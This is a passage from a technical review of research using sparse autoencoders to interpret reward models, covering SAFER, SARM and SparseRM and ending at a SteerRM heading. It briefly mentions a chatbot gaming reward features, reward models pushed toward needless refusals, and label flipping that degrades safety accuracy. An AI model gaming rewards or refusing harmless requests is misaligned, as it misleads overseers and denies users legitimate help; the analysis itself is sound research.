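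Riggs conceded part of the point, saying he had little confidence that his current method could find spurious features across a large dataset without a starting hypothesis. His procedure is to write examples and counterexamples of a suspected pattern, run attribution patching on both, and keep the features that affect only the examples. Without a hypothesis, the top-ranked features tend to include some that fire on almost all text, and these have to be removed first.

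But he argued that features have an advantage when a researcher edits texts, because any edit changes several things at once. Someone who shortens a response to test for length may also delete the punctuation at the end, and the change in score then reflects both. With a dictionary, the researcher can list which reward-relevant features the edit added or removed and ablate them separately.

The argument is sound, but the post only partly supports it. Riggs noticed the effect of punctuation on the "I don't know" responses by comparing their scores, which is the reader's method. The second repetition feature supports him better, since few people would have thought to test the punctuation after a repeated sentence. Neither Riggs nor the reader ran the comparison that would settle the question, in which two groups of researchers look for flaws in the same reward model, one with a dictionary and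 one without. Riggs listed baselines as future work and suggested training simple probes directly on the reward to see whether they explained more of it.

### What the training data rewards

Another commenter, gwern, found the features superficial. Penalizing all URLs is a poor preference for a reward model, since language models know many useful URLs. He asked whether the SAE could express only simple features and had missed a more sophisticated computation, or whether preference learning really was that crude.

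A commenter called nostalgebraist looked for the answer in the training data. He counted the preference pairs in the HH-RLHF training set in which only one of the two responses contained a given string:

| String | Only in chosen | Only in rejected | Share in rejected | Penalty that fits the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 83% | 1.55 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 58% | 0.33 |

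The last column follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the string were the only information the reward model had about a pair, its loss would be lowest when its predicted probability matched the observed share. For URLs, this requires a reward gap of ln(940/199) = 1.55 points.

So the data support the URL penalty, even if it is a bad rule for a chatbot. For "I don't know", however, the counts support a penalty of only a third of a point, while feature 11612 lowered the score in Riggs's example by 1.23. The comparison is rough, because Riggs was looking at the responses that the feature affected most, and the phrase probably tends to occur in evasive answers that annotators disliked for other reasons. Still, it suggests that the feature represents more than the phrase itself. *What's In My Human Feedback?* has since made the counting method more systematic by using SAEs to find such patterns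 in seven preference datasets without a list of strings to search for.

The counts also show that the simple rule often fails, since the response with the URL was the better one in 199 pairs. nostalgebraist suggested that the reward model might get such pairs wrong, or might get them right for one of three reasons. Other features might outweigh the URL features, the URL features might fire less there because they respond to something narrower than URLs, or the model might rely on features that the SAE never learned. Running the SAE on those 199 pairs would have helped distinguish these cases, but nobody in the thread reported doing so. Riggs's 2,000 pairs are a poor substitute, because pairs that the reward model gets wrong or barely gets right are unlikely to have the largest gaps in favour of the chosen response.

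nostalgebraist also questioned the hand-written prompts. A chatbot trained on HH-RLHF would rarely write "Thank you. No problem!" after stating the capital of France. If the reward model scores ordinary responses sensibly and fails only on strange ones, the tests show that it is fragile on unfamiliar text, not that it judges all text crudely. Riggs thought this was the most likely explanation for the thank-you features. As far as he knew, the assistant in the dataset never thanks itself and replies in the same turn, though he had not checked. It is a weaker defence for URLs, which appear in more than a thousand of the training pairs.

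The distinction matters less once a reward model is used to train a chatbot, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever responses score best, even if they are strange. Another commenter therefore saw the results as a reason to keep a tuned model close to the model it started from, which is the purpose of the usual penalty in reinforcement learning.

### A weak and old reward model

Riggs blamed the silliest features mainly on the model. The labels in HH-RLHF are inconsistent, the base model was small and had few complex features, and the reward model did not separate chosen from rejected responses well. The average reward gap between them was 1.04 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen response a 74 percent probability of being preferred.

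Riggs added that the reward model had trained only on the pairs after the first 20,000, and that the average gap on those 136,000 or so was 1.36. The two averages are hard to reconcile. If both are right, the first 20,000 pairs must have an average gap of about −1.1, so the model scored the rejected responses higher on average on data it had not seen. The averages probably come from different samples, but if they don't, the model was much worse than Riggs suggested.

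He said he would be very surprised if a reward model for ChatGPT had the same problems. The study contains no evidence on that, since it covers a single model built on a base model from 2021. Its list of features is of historical interest but doesn't show what current reward models favour. Finding that out requires dictionaries trained on newer models, such as those in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*.

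## 2025: Safety features found by comparing chosen and rejected responses

In SAFER, posted in July 2025 and revised in January 2026, Shi and colleagues used human labels instead of the reward model's score to find features that matter to the model. They looked for features that fire more on chosen responses than on rejected ones, or the reverse, and kept the ones related to safety. They then used those features to decide which preference pairs to remove from the training data.

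### The reward models and their dictionaries

Shi and colleagues built the reward models from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, Meta's 2024 family of open language models. They trained the models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs from the public datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Many of the prompts ask for something harmful, such as another person's credit card details, and in many pairs one response refuses while the other complies.

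Accuracy was measured on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench, a public test in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. The 1B model got 92.3 percent of the safety pairs and 89.4 percent of the chat pairs right.

The SAEs are TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. In the 1B model, they take the residual stream after layer 12 of 16 as input. Shi and colleagues trained each SAE first on general text and then on the preference data, where they used only the tokens that end sentences, because only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. For example, "I cannot help you hide" and "I cannot help you enough" share their first four words, so the refusal can be distinguished from the pleasantry only at a later token.

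### The contrastive score

For each feature i, let f_i⁺ be its average strength on the chosen responses and f_i⁻ its average strength on the rejected ones. The contrastive score is

s_i = (f_i⁺ − f_i⁻) / (f_i⁺ + f_i⁻ + C)

where C is a positive constant. The score lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive if the feature fires more on chosen responses. Dividing by the sum makes strong and weak features comparable, and C prevents features that hardly ever fire from getting extreme scores.

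If C is 0.2, a feature that averages 0.6 on chosen responses and 0.2 on rejected ones scores 0.4/1.0, or 0.4. A feature that averages 0.006 and 0.002 has the same three-to-one ratio but scores 0.004/0.208, or about 0.02. Without C, both would score 0.5.

A feature can differ strongly between chosen and rejected responses without being related to safety, since the responses also differ in length, tone and detail. Shi and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4o the tokens on which each feature fired, with the activations and surrounding text, and asked it to rate the feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Features for everyday queries rate a 1. Features for unsafe content and for refusals both rate a 5, so the rating doesn't indicate whether a feature represents good or bad behaviour. They kept 32 features.

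People rated 500 features by the same rubric, and more than 80 percent of their ratings were identical to GPT-4o's. Chance could produce that much agreement if most features got the same rating. For example, if both raters independently gave a 1 to a random 90 percent of the features, they would still agree on at least 81 percent. Features picked by the contrastive score were also rated more relevant to safety than randomly picked ones. This suggests that the formula finds safety-related text, as one would hope, since the pairs were collected to contrast safe and unsafe answers.

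### Features whose sign and description disagree

Feature 1472 is described as harmful content, yet its contrastive score is 0.59. If C were zero, that score would mean the feature fires 3.9 times as strongly on chosen responses as on rejected ones, and a positive C makes the ratio higher. Shi and colleagues write that the reward model favours the chosen response in a pair about classism because feature 1472 fires strongly on it. Taken literally, this means that the model rewards harmful content.

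A more likely explanation is that the feature fires on text about harm, whether the response commits the harm or condemns it. For example, a response that objects to classism has to mention it. If the annotators usually chose such responses, the feature would get a positive score even though its top texts looked harmful to GPT-4o.

Feature 11702 has the opposite mismatch. Shi and colleagues list it as "harmful or unsafe content" among their "negative features", which they associate with unsafe behaviour. According to both GPT-4o's explanation and the human one, though, it fires on text about avoiding harm and promoting respect and consent. The names of both features give the topic of the text but not the response's attitude to it, and a safety judgement depends on that attitude. Ablating the two features would show whether each one raises or lowers the score.

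### Removing pairs from the training data

Shi and colleagues mainly tested the 32 features by using them to find bad training examples. They combined the features' activations on the two responses into a safety score for each pair. A high score means that the chosen response is the safer one, as judged by the features. They removed the pairs with the lowest scores, trained new reward models on the rest, and compared them with models trained after removing the same number of pairs at random or based on the reward. Four percent of the data is about 4,100 pairs.

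The table gives the accuracy of the new models on the safety pairs, in percent.

| Pairs removed | 1B, random | 1B, reward-based | 1B, safety features | 3B, random | 3B, reward-based | 3B, safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92.57 | 92.70 | 93.06 | 94.59 | 95.36 | 95.41 |
| 4% | 92.97 | 92.84 | 94.20 | 94.32 | 94.46 | 96.46 |
| 6% | 92.03 | 92.16 | 93.33 | 94.73 | 94.73 | 95.56 |
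| 8% | 92.84 | 92.99 | 93.38 | 94.73 | 94.81 | 95.95 |
| 10% | 91.22 | 92.16 | 93.42 | 94.05 | 94.32 | 95.76 |

Feature-based selection outperforms the other methods at every level in both models. On average, it beats random removal by 1.2 points in the 1B model and 1.3 in the 3B model, and reward-based removal by about a point in each. Accuracy on chat pairs was roughly the same across methods.

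These differences are small. The safety section of RewardBench has 740 pairs, so one point is about seven pairs. With random removal, the 1B model's scores varied by 1.75 points from one removal level to another, which gives an idea of how much retraining changes the result by chance. Shi and colleagues argue that scores peak at 4 percent because heavier removal starts to discard rare but informative borderline cases, but with fluctuations of that size, the peak could just as well be luck.

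The paper's tables are also inconsistent. At 8 percent removal, the feature method scores 93.38 in the 1B model and 95.95 in the 3B model in the main results, but 92.86 and 94.83 in a later comparison of SAE training methods. If the lower figures are correct, the advantage at 8 percent disappears in both models. The feature method would still lead at the other removal levels, but by a margin that depends on a handful of test pairs.

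In further runs on the 1B model, features from layer 4, a quarter of the way up, did no better than random removal, with an average accuracy of 92.0 percent. Features from layer 8 reached 94.3 percent. A dictionary of half the size did slightly better on average than the standard one, so the exact settings matter little. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose chatbot, rate the pairs directly. Removal based on its ratings gave an average of 92.2 percent, again no better than random. This comparison is the most useful because most developers would try asking a language model first.

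Shi and colleagues also found that flipping labels selected with these features could substantially lower a reward model's safety accuracy with little effect on chat.

### Which pairs get low scores

Shi and colleagues call the removal "denoising", which implies that the lowest-scoring pairs are mislabelled or of poor quality. Their appendix shows six pairs with negative safety scores, and only one is clearly mislabelled in terms of safety. In that pair, the user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught, the chosen response explains how, and the rejected one advises against it.

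In two others, the rejected response refuses a request that is harmless or nearly so. One user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story" and gets a lecture about harming living beings. Another wants to make an animated image from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The annotators preferred the responses that helped, and a good reward model should score them higher. But the refusals score as safer on these features, so each pair gets a low score.

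In two more pairs, the chosen response looks safer than the rejected one. In one, the assistant declines to write a story that ties offensive traits to a French accent. In the other, it answers a request for rude remarks with milder ones than those in the rejected response, but this pair has the lowest score of the six, −7.26. In the last pair, both responses offer ways to manipulate an online vote.

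The appendix uses these pairs to illustrate individual features, so they are not a random sample of what the method removed, and some may have scored too high to be removed. But they suggest that the ranking partly measures how much more the chosen response sounds like a refusal. Removing low-scoring pairs would then also remove examples that teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals. About a third of the safety pairs in RewardBench test for this preference, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. Separate accuracy figures for those pairs would show whether the reward model got worse on them while its total scores rose.

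### Surface cues

Refusals in these datasets often open with the same few phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". A feature that responds only to those phrases would get a high contrastive score and a relevance rating of 5, and it would sort the data fairly well.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, ran the kind of control that would detect this, though on an ordinary language model rather than a reward model. They trained an SAE, also with 16,384 features, on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems, taken from reinforcement-learning runs. They used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the two groups, where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are tight and far apart.

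All the features together scored 0.005. The score rose to 0.79 after the researchers kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and projected them into a low-dimensional map. But they had selected those features for separating these same texts. An SAE trained on ordinary text had no features that met their selection threshold.

They then tried to separate the groups without any activations. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one 75 percent of the time on texts not used in training. Ranking by three facts about the solution's form (its length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it had a boxed final answer) was correct 70 percent of the time. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that most of the separation reflected whether a solution was complete rather than how good its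 reasoning was.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, since the 70 percent has an uncertainty of 20 points either way and the study reports single runs. The evidence for the word-frequency result is stronger, and it suggests a simple baseline for the safety features. One could train the same kind of classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses, remove the pairs where its prediction most strongly contradicts the label, and retrain. If accuracy rose as much as it did with the SAE, the features would have added little beyond word frequencies. The GPT-4o-mini comparison doesn't answer this question, because GPT-4o-mini was asked for its opinion without having learned from the labels which phrases go with chosen responses.

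### Does the score depend on these features?

The contrastive score measures only a feature's association with the labels and does not include the reward, although Shi and colleagues present their method as a way to explain what a reward model does.

The accuracy figures come from new reward models trained on edited data, so they show that the features sort pairs well, but not that the original model's score depends on them. The untuned Llama models can presumably also distinguish abusive text from polite text, so a dictionary trained on one of them might sort the pairs just as well. Repeating the removal experiment with such a dictionary would show whether the reward training contributed anything to the features.

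One appendix does include an intervention, which amplifies a feature instead of ablating it. Feature 3389 fires on refusals to take part in harmful activities and on text that discourages violence and hate speech. Shi and colleagues multiplied its activation by five while the reward model scored 20 randomly selected safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The chosen responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. In one example safety pair, the chosen response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected response's score did not change.

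This is the study's only causal evidence that the direction of feature 3389 raises the reward. The effect on chat pairs is tiny because the feature rarely fires there, and multiplying a zero activation by five leaves it at zero, so the result doesn't show that the score is insensitive to the feature in chat. The averages cover only the chosen responses, while preference depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. The study also didn't amplify an unrelated feature to the same degree for comparison, so part of the rise could be a general reaction to an unusually large activation.

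The experiment also doesn't show how much the feature matters at its normal strength. If the score responded linearly, multiplying the activation by five would add four times the feature's usual effect, so ablating it would lower the score by about 0.26 points. Between two otherwise equal responses, a gap of that size gives the higher-scoring one a 56 percent chance of being preferred. But the layers above may respond quite differently to a fivefold activation, so the actual drop could be larger or smaller.

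Ablation would measure each feature's effect on the reward directly. Researchers could remove each of the 32 features in turn, as in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, and compare the results with those for random features of similar strength. This would show the direction and size of every effect, including whether features with positive contrastive scores raise the reward, as the explanation of feature 1472 assumes. The appendices of SAFER contain no such test. Shi and colleagues call the amplification experiment preliminary and leave a fuller study to future work. Compute probably wasn't the obstacle, since ablating 32 features takes 32 extra runs per text, while training their reward models took about 150 GPU-hours.

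For one dictionary, Shi and colleagues could have got part of the answer from the weights alone. One variant they tried on the 1B model was an SAE at layer 16, the last layer, where the reward alignments would have shown which features raise the score and which lower it, apart from the effect of the normalisation step. They used this dictionary to select data, as they did the others. In a later design by Zhang and colleagues, who include several of the same authors, the value head gives every feature its own weight, including the safety features.

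Another way to connect safety features with behaviour is to change the reward model and observe both. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla added an information bottleneck, a stage inside the reward model that is penalised during training for passing on information about the text. The penalty is meant to remove accidental patterns and keep what matters for preference. They trained SAEs on the representations just before and after the bottleneck, in models tuned with safety data, and tracked the features as they raised the penalty. The features they classed as spurious disappeared completely, but the safety features also weakened. Ordinary reward models had a higher average score across RewardBench than the best model with a bottleneck. Because a bottleneck compresses everything at once, the drop in accuracy can't be traced to the weaker safety features or to any other single loss.

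## 2025: Reward models that compute their score from dictionary features

Ablation and attribution patching show how a feature affects a score that the model computes from an activation vector. In August 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed SARM (sparse autoencoder-enhanced reward model), in which the value head receives feature strengths instead. The score is a weighted sum of these strengths, so each feature's effect can be read off directly. Three months later, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary to train a much smaller scorer on about a thousand preference pairs per task. Both papers appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

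SARM is an alternative to an older kind of interpretable reward model, which predicts ratings for named attributes, such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and combines them into a score. The older approach requires annotators to rate responses on every attribute, and it doesn't explain the attribute ratings themselves. SARM needs only ordinary preference pairs because it computes its score from SAE features instead of attribute ratings.

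### Building SARM

Zhang and colleagues started from Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran the model on about a billion tokens of web text and recorded the activations at the middle layer, keeping only the last token of each sentence.
2. They trained a TopK SAE on these vectors, with 16 times as many features as the vector has entries. The number of active features is 3/64 of the vector's length. For the 8B model, that makes 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time.
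3. They discarded every layer above the SAE and attached a linear value head to the encoder, with one weight per feature.
4. They froze the encoder and trained the remaining lower layers and the value head on about 80,000 preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

As in SAFER, the SAE takes input only from the ends of sentences. The finished model doesn't use the SAE's decoder. It keeps 16 of the 8B model's 32 layers and has 4.3 billion parameters including the encoder, so Zhang and colleagues call it SARM-4B.

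### An exact sum

Let x be the activation vector at the last token, b a learned constant vector, and u_i the row of the encoder matrix that belongs to feature i. The feature's strength is

z_i = u_i·(x − b) if this is among the k largest values, and 0 otherwise

and the score is

r = Σ z_i w_i

where w_i is the value head's weight for feature i. In an ordinary reward model, the dictionary leaves part of the score unexplained, as Nadaf also notes for the SAE tools in reward-lens. In SARM, nothing is left over, because information that the encoder misses cannot reach the head. The reward gap between responses A and B splits exactly as well:

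r_A − r_B = Σ w_i (z_i^A − z_i^B)

There are also no later layers that could amplify or cancel a feature, so deleting a feature's term from the sum changes the score by exactly its contribution, z_i w_i.

This makes it easy to edit a preference. Adding δ to a feature's weight w_i changes a response's score by δz_i, where z_i is the feature's activation, so scores don't change for responses where the feature is inactive. In an invented example, a feature with a weight of 0.0008 has an activation of 50 on response A and 0 on response B, which contributes 0.04 points to the difference between their scores. Multiplying the weight by ten raises that contribution to 0.4 points.

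Zhang and colleagues attribute this selectivity partly to the features being nearly orthogonal, but the zeros alone guarantee it. Orthogonality would matter for a similar edit to an ordinary value head, which has no separate weight for each feature. The obvious edit there is to add δd_i, a multiple of the feature's decoder direction, to the head's weight vector w. This changes the score by δ(d_i·h), which is rarely zero, and changes the reward alignment of any other feature j by δ(d_i·d_j). The two repetition features that Riggs found had a cosine similarity of 0.14, so an edit to one would change the other's reward alignment by 14 percent as much.

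A developer could get the same selectivity with an ordinary reward model by running an SAE alongside it and adding δf_i to the score. SARM's advantage is that feature i affects the score only through w_i, so setting w_i to zero removes the feature's influence completely. The preference may remain, however, if other features represent the same concept.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

Computing the score from only 192 numbers could make a reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five domains, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25 percent. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on it, a model has to score every correct answer above the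 wrong ones and give the correct answers similar scores. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Domain | SARM-4B | SARM-4B, SAE trained on all tokens | SARM-4B, random encoder | Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68.5 | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 82.9 |
| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 |
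| Safety | 91.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 94.2 | 87.3 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 92.5 | 88.2 | 94.1 | 73.4 |
| Ties | 79.6 | 72.5 | 64.9 | 71.7 | 85.4 |
| Overall | 73.6 | 71.5 | 68.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 |

SARM-4B has a higher overall score than the twelve baselines Zhang and colleagues chose, but not the best score of all models, as they write. Malik and colleagues had already listed nine models with higher scores, led by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 77.2. One of the nine, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, also uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama and scored 73.9. The released model's card, *SARM*, lists it as 18th on the public leaderboard in December 2025, with a score of 73.79.

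The Skywork model is the most informative baseline because it uses the same size of Llama model and comes from the group that published SARM's training pairs. SARM-4B beats it by 1.8 points with half the layers, which is a good result for an interpretable model. But most of the lead comes from the Ties domain, which has only 102 prompts. Averaged over the other five domains, the lead is 0.7 points.

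The SAE may not be the reason for the lead either. Zhang and colleagues made three passes through the training data, and Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can improve a reward model. A fair control would be an ordinary value head on the same 16 layers, trained on the same data for three passes. The paper has no such control, so it shows that SARM is competitive but not how much the dictionary helps or hurts.

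Built on the 3B Llama, SARM scored 36.2 with the dictionary at layer 7, 62.5 at layer 14 (the middle layer), 64.2 at layer 21, and 62.9 with all 28 layers. The upper half of the model therefore seems to add little. But the 62.9 may be a copying error, because the domain scores in its row match those of a model with a larger dictionary, except for a difference of 0.05 in one domain. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare these models with an ordinary reward model built on the 3B Llama.

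### The features and their weights

To find out what SARM's features respond to, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished model on RM-Bench, a preference dataset it had not trained on. They gave GPT-4o the texts on which each feature fired and asked it to explain the pattern and rate its consistency from 1 to 5. They present ten features as examples:

| Feature | Description | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
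| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| 36785 | Guidance and support | +3.60 |
| 57250 | Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +3.51 |
| 30565 | Instructions for illegal actions | −5.46 |
| 11941 | Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
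| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |

All ten weights have the sign their descriptions suggest. This is stronger evidence than a contrastive score because the weight is used to calculate the reward. But these are ten selected examples from a dictionary of 65,536 features. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often sign and description agree across the dictionary, or how many features GPT-4o found consistent.

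The sample texts fit the descriptions less well than the signs do. Feature 60427, "ethical considerations", fires on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Feature 13950, "derogatory and offensive", fires on advice to live frugally and use aliases, although GPT-4o reported no significant deviations from the pattern. Features 58353 and 5500 have different descriptions but share a sample sentence about reusable code. Zhang and colleagues also illustrate their method with a "profanity" feature whose sample texts include "I made a decision to stop cussing." As with SAFER's harm features, the name gives the topic of the text but not the attitude expressed toward it.

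SARM reads only the last token, so its features mostly describe how a response ends. The sample texts for its two calculation features mostly end by stating a final answer. Two of the texts for feature 57250 finish what appears to be the same heat calculation, one with 2,508 joules and the other with 2,496. If the problem is about 50 grams of water, which fits the visible numbers, only 2,508 is right. The feature fires on both, so its positive weight may reward finishing a calculation rather than getting it right. The two can be closely linked in reasoning data, where Nagilla and colleagues found a boxed final answer in 99 percent of their high-reward solutions and 69 percent of their low-reward ones.

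### Many small weights

A feature with a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁴ would need a strength of 1,250 to move the score by one point. Zhang and colleagues don't give the strengths, so we can't tell whether a few features dominate the score or many each add a little. A sum of 192 small terms is hard to interpret, even if it is exact and every term has a good description.

The training settings may partly explain the size of the weights. With 80,000 pairs, batches of 512 and three passes, the head gets about 470 updates. According to the card for the starting checkpoint, *SARM*, the head's weights began at zero. The learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶, and Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by at most roughly that much per update. If Zhang and colleagues used Adam here, as they did for the SAE, no weight could end up much larger than 19 × 10⁻⁴. All ten example weights are within a factor of 2.6 of each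 other, which may reflect the short training as much as the importance of the features. A feature's importance for a given response depends on z_i w_i, so ranking features by weight alone could be misleading.

A simple test would be to sort the 192 contributions for each response and count how many are needed to account for most of the reward gap. Zhang and colleagues didn't do this, but they did vary the number of active features. On the 3B Llama, SARM scored 62.0 with 48 active features and 62.5 with the standard 144. Developers could therefore sum a third as many features while losing little accuracy, which would make each score easier to check by hand.

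### Features that may have changed meaning

The order of the training steps creates another problem. The SAE learned its features from the original Llama's activations. Later training changed the layers that produce those activations but left the encoder's weights frozen, so the encoder receives different inputs from the ones it was trained on.

The changes probably affect what the features represent. Increasing a feature's strength by one unit changes the score by the feature's weight, w_i. Training can therefore raise the score of a chosen response by strengthening any active feature with a positive weight, whatever that feature originally represented, and lower the score of a rejected response by weakening such features. A feature for calculations might gradually come to respond to anything annotators liked about worked solutions.

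When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a randomly initialised linear layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. They take this as confirmation that SARM uses the structure the SAE has learned. Pretraining the encoder clearly helps, although nearly half of the drop comes from Ties, and accuracy on maths rose slightly. But the version with the random encoder still beat GPT-4o, which scored 64.9, so the lower layers can support a good score without learned SAE features. A sum over random features would be just as exact as SARM's but would explain nothing, so neither exactness nor accuracy shows that the features are meaningful.

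GPT-4o wrote its descriptions from the finished model's activations, so they at least refer to what the features respond to after training. But readable descriptions are weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests language-model SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. With a random encoder, about 30 percent of the features still scored above 0.7 on an automated interpretation test. GPT-4o might therefore have found ten features with readable descriptions in the random-encoder version of SARM too, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this.

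They also didn't measure whether the features changed. They could have run the original and retrained layers on the same texts and compared when each feature fires, or reattached the decoder and checked whether it still reconstructs the activations. Freezing the lower layers as well would prevent the problem, but then only the head could learn the preferences, which would probably reduce accuracy.

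### Raising the weight of a safety feature

Zhang and colleagues tested weight editing on one feature, although they refer to a subset of safety-related features in their introduction. They chose the feature with the highest contrastive score, the measure used in SAFER, on the safety part of RM-Bench. They multiplied its weight by a constant and compared the scores of RewardBench 2 responses before and after. The target group was the chosen responses to safety prompts, and the comparison group was all other responses, including the rejected responses to the same prompts.

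The target group's scores clearly rose, while the comparison group's hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues show this as two pairs of distributions and give neither the constant nor the average change. They conclude that the features are "causally controllable", but it already follows from the formula that changing a weight changes the score wherever the feature fires and nowhere else. The experiment adds evidence that this feature fires often on the target group and rarely, or weakly, on the rest.

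That doesn't show that it is a feature for safety. In the safety domain of RewardBench 2, each chosen response correctly declines the request and the three rejected ones comply, so a feature for the phrase "I can't help with that" would produce the same two graphs. To tell the two apart, the test would have to include needless refusals of harmless requests, and the comparison group probably contains few of those. If the edited model also scored these refusals higher, a developer who raised the weight to improve safety would be training a chatbot to refuse too much.

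Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy after the edit either. A larger weight raises the scores of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones, so accuracy on this safety domain should rise or stay the same, but the effect on other kinds of preference is unknown.

### SparseRM: a small head on selected directions

Liu and colleagues designed SparseRM so that developers could train it with little data and computing power. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses SAEs that others had published for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Most of these SAEs were trained on the base models, but SparseRM applies them to the chat versions. *SteerRM* (2026) extends this kind of reuse to existing reward models.

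The method has three steps:

1. For each response in a set of preference pairs, run the SAE on the last token's activation and note which features fire. For each feature, subtract the share of rejected responses on which it fires from the share of chosen ones. Keep the 128 features with the highest differences and the 128 with the lowest.
2. Take the dot product of the activation with the decoder direction of each selected feature. This turns every response into a list of 256 numbers.
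3. Feed these numbers to a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units, which outputs the score. Train it to score the chosen response above the rejected one by at least a fixed margin.

The small network has about 130,000 parameters, less than 1 percent of the number that the compared methods train. It learned from about 1,000 pairs for each of three tasks. Two tasks concern safety and use data from PKU-SafeRLHF and a red-teaming dataset. The third uses true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions.

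SparseRM lacks SARM's exact sum, for two reasons. The small network is nonlinear, so no feature has a fixed weight. The 256 inputs are also not feature strengths. If the decoder directions have length one, the input for feature j is

x·d_j = f_j + Σ f_i (d_i·d_j) + b_dec·d_j + e·d_j

where the sum covers all the other features. Every feature that overlaps with d_j adds to the input, as does the reconstruction error e. An input can be large even when its own feature is inactive.

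Liu and colleagues chose these inputs because they worked better than the strengths themselves, most of which are zero on any one response. The table shows the percentage accuracy on Gemma-2-9B with different inputs.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
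| Dot products with the selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole activation vector | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Selecting directions with the SAE helps a little, beating random directions by 1.4 to 2.9 points. But even random directions reach 88 to 93 percent, so the language model's activations already separate these responses well. The whole vector, without the SAE, does as well or slightly better. The high accuracy therefore comes mostly from Gemma and the datasets rather than the dictionary.

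Liu and colleagues report a benefit from the SAE in a different test. They had a chatbot write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, discarded the pairs in which the reward model preferred the incorrect one, and trained the chatbot on the rest. With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM led to better chatbots than the whole-vector version on all three tasks, by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points. They suggest that the selected directions change less when the text comes from a chatbot instead of the training data, and cite higher cosine similarities between the two kinds of text as support. But cosine similarities in two different spaces are hard to compare, since a shared constant part may inflate only one of them. Random directions would have been a useful baseline here too, because reducing the input to 256 numbers could itself make the small network more robust.

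Liu and colleagues base their case for interpretability on ten features for TruthfulQA, with descriptions from the public database Neuronpedia. They consider four directly related to judging whether a statement is correct: concluding statements, negation, joking, and "WRONG, untrue remarks". The negation feature may be a shortcut, since the true answer to a question about a popular myth often denies the myth. Liu and colleagues don't test how much any of the ten features affects the score.

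### Explaining a model built for the purpose

SARM's sum explains SARM's own scores, but not why the Skywork model scores one response above another. The two models have similar accuracy and learned from related data, but two reward models can rank responses the same way for different reasons. For example, one may give higher scores to polite closings and the other to longer responses. One could train a SARM to reproduce an existing reward model's scores instead of human labels, then measure how well it predicts that model's reward gaps, including on pairs that model ranks wrongly. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tried this.

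This limitation doesn't matter to a developer who is willing to use SARM in place of an ordinary reward model, but nobody has shown that SARM works well in that role. Zhang and colleagues claim "superior alignment performance" in their abstract, but they are referring to RewardBench 2 scores and didn't train a chatbot with SARM. Malik and colleagues found that a high benchmark score does not ensure a good chatbot after reinforcement learning, particularly if the reward model and the chatbot come from different model families. Reinforcement learning would also be a harder test of the features than a fixed set of responses, because the chatbot could learn to write whatever activates the positively weighted features.

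## 2025–2026: Features for format, style and length

Many reward models favour headings, bullet points and bold text, and may score a neatly formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one. In *SteerRM*, posted in March 2026, Sun, Yu and colleagues looked for the features behind this preference in six reward models and suppressed those features without training anything. Their SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which all six reward models are derived from.

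### Pairs that differ only in formatting

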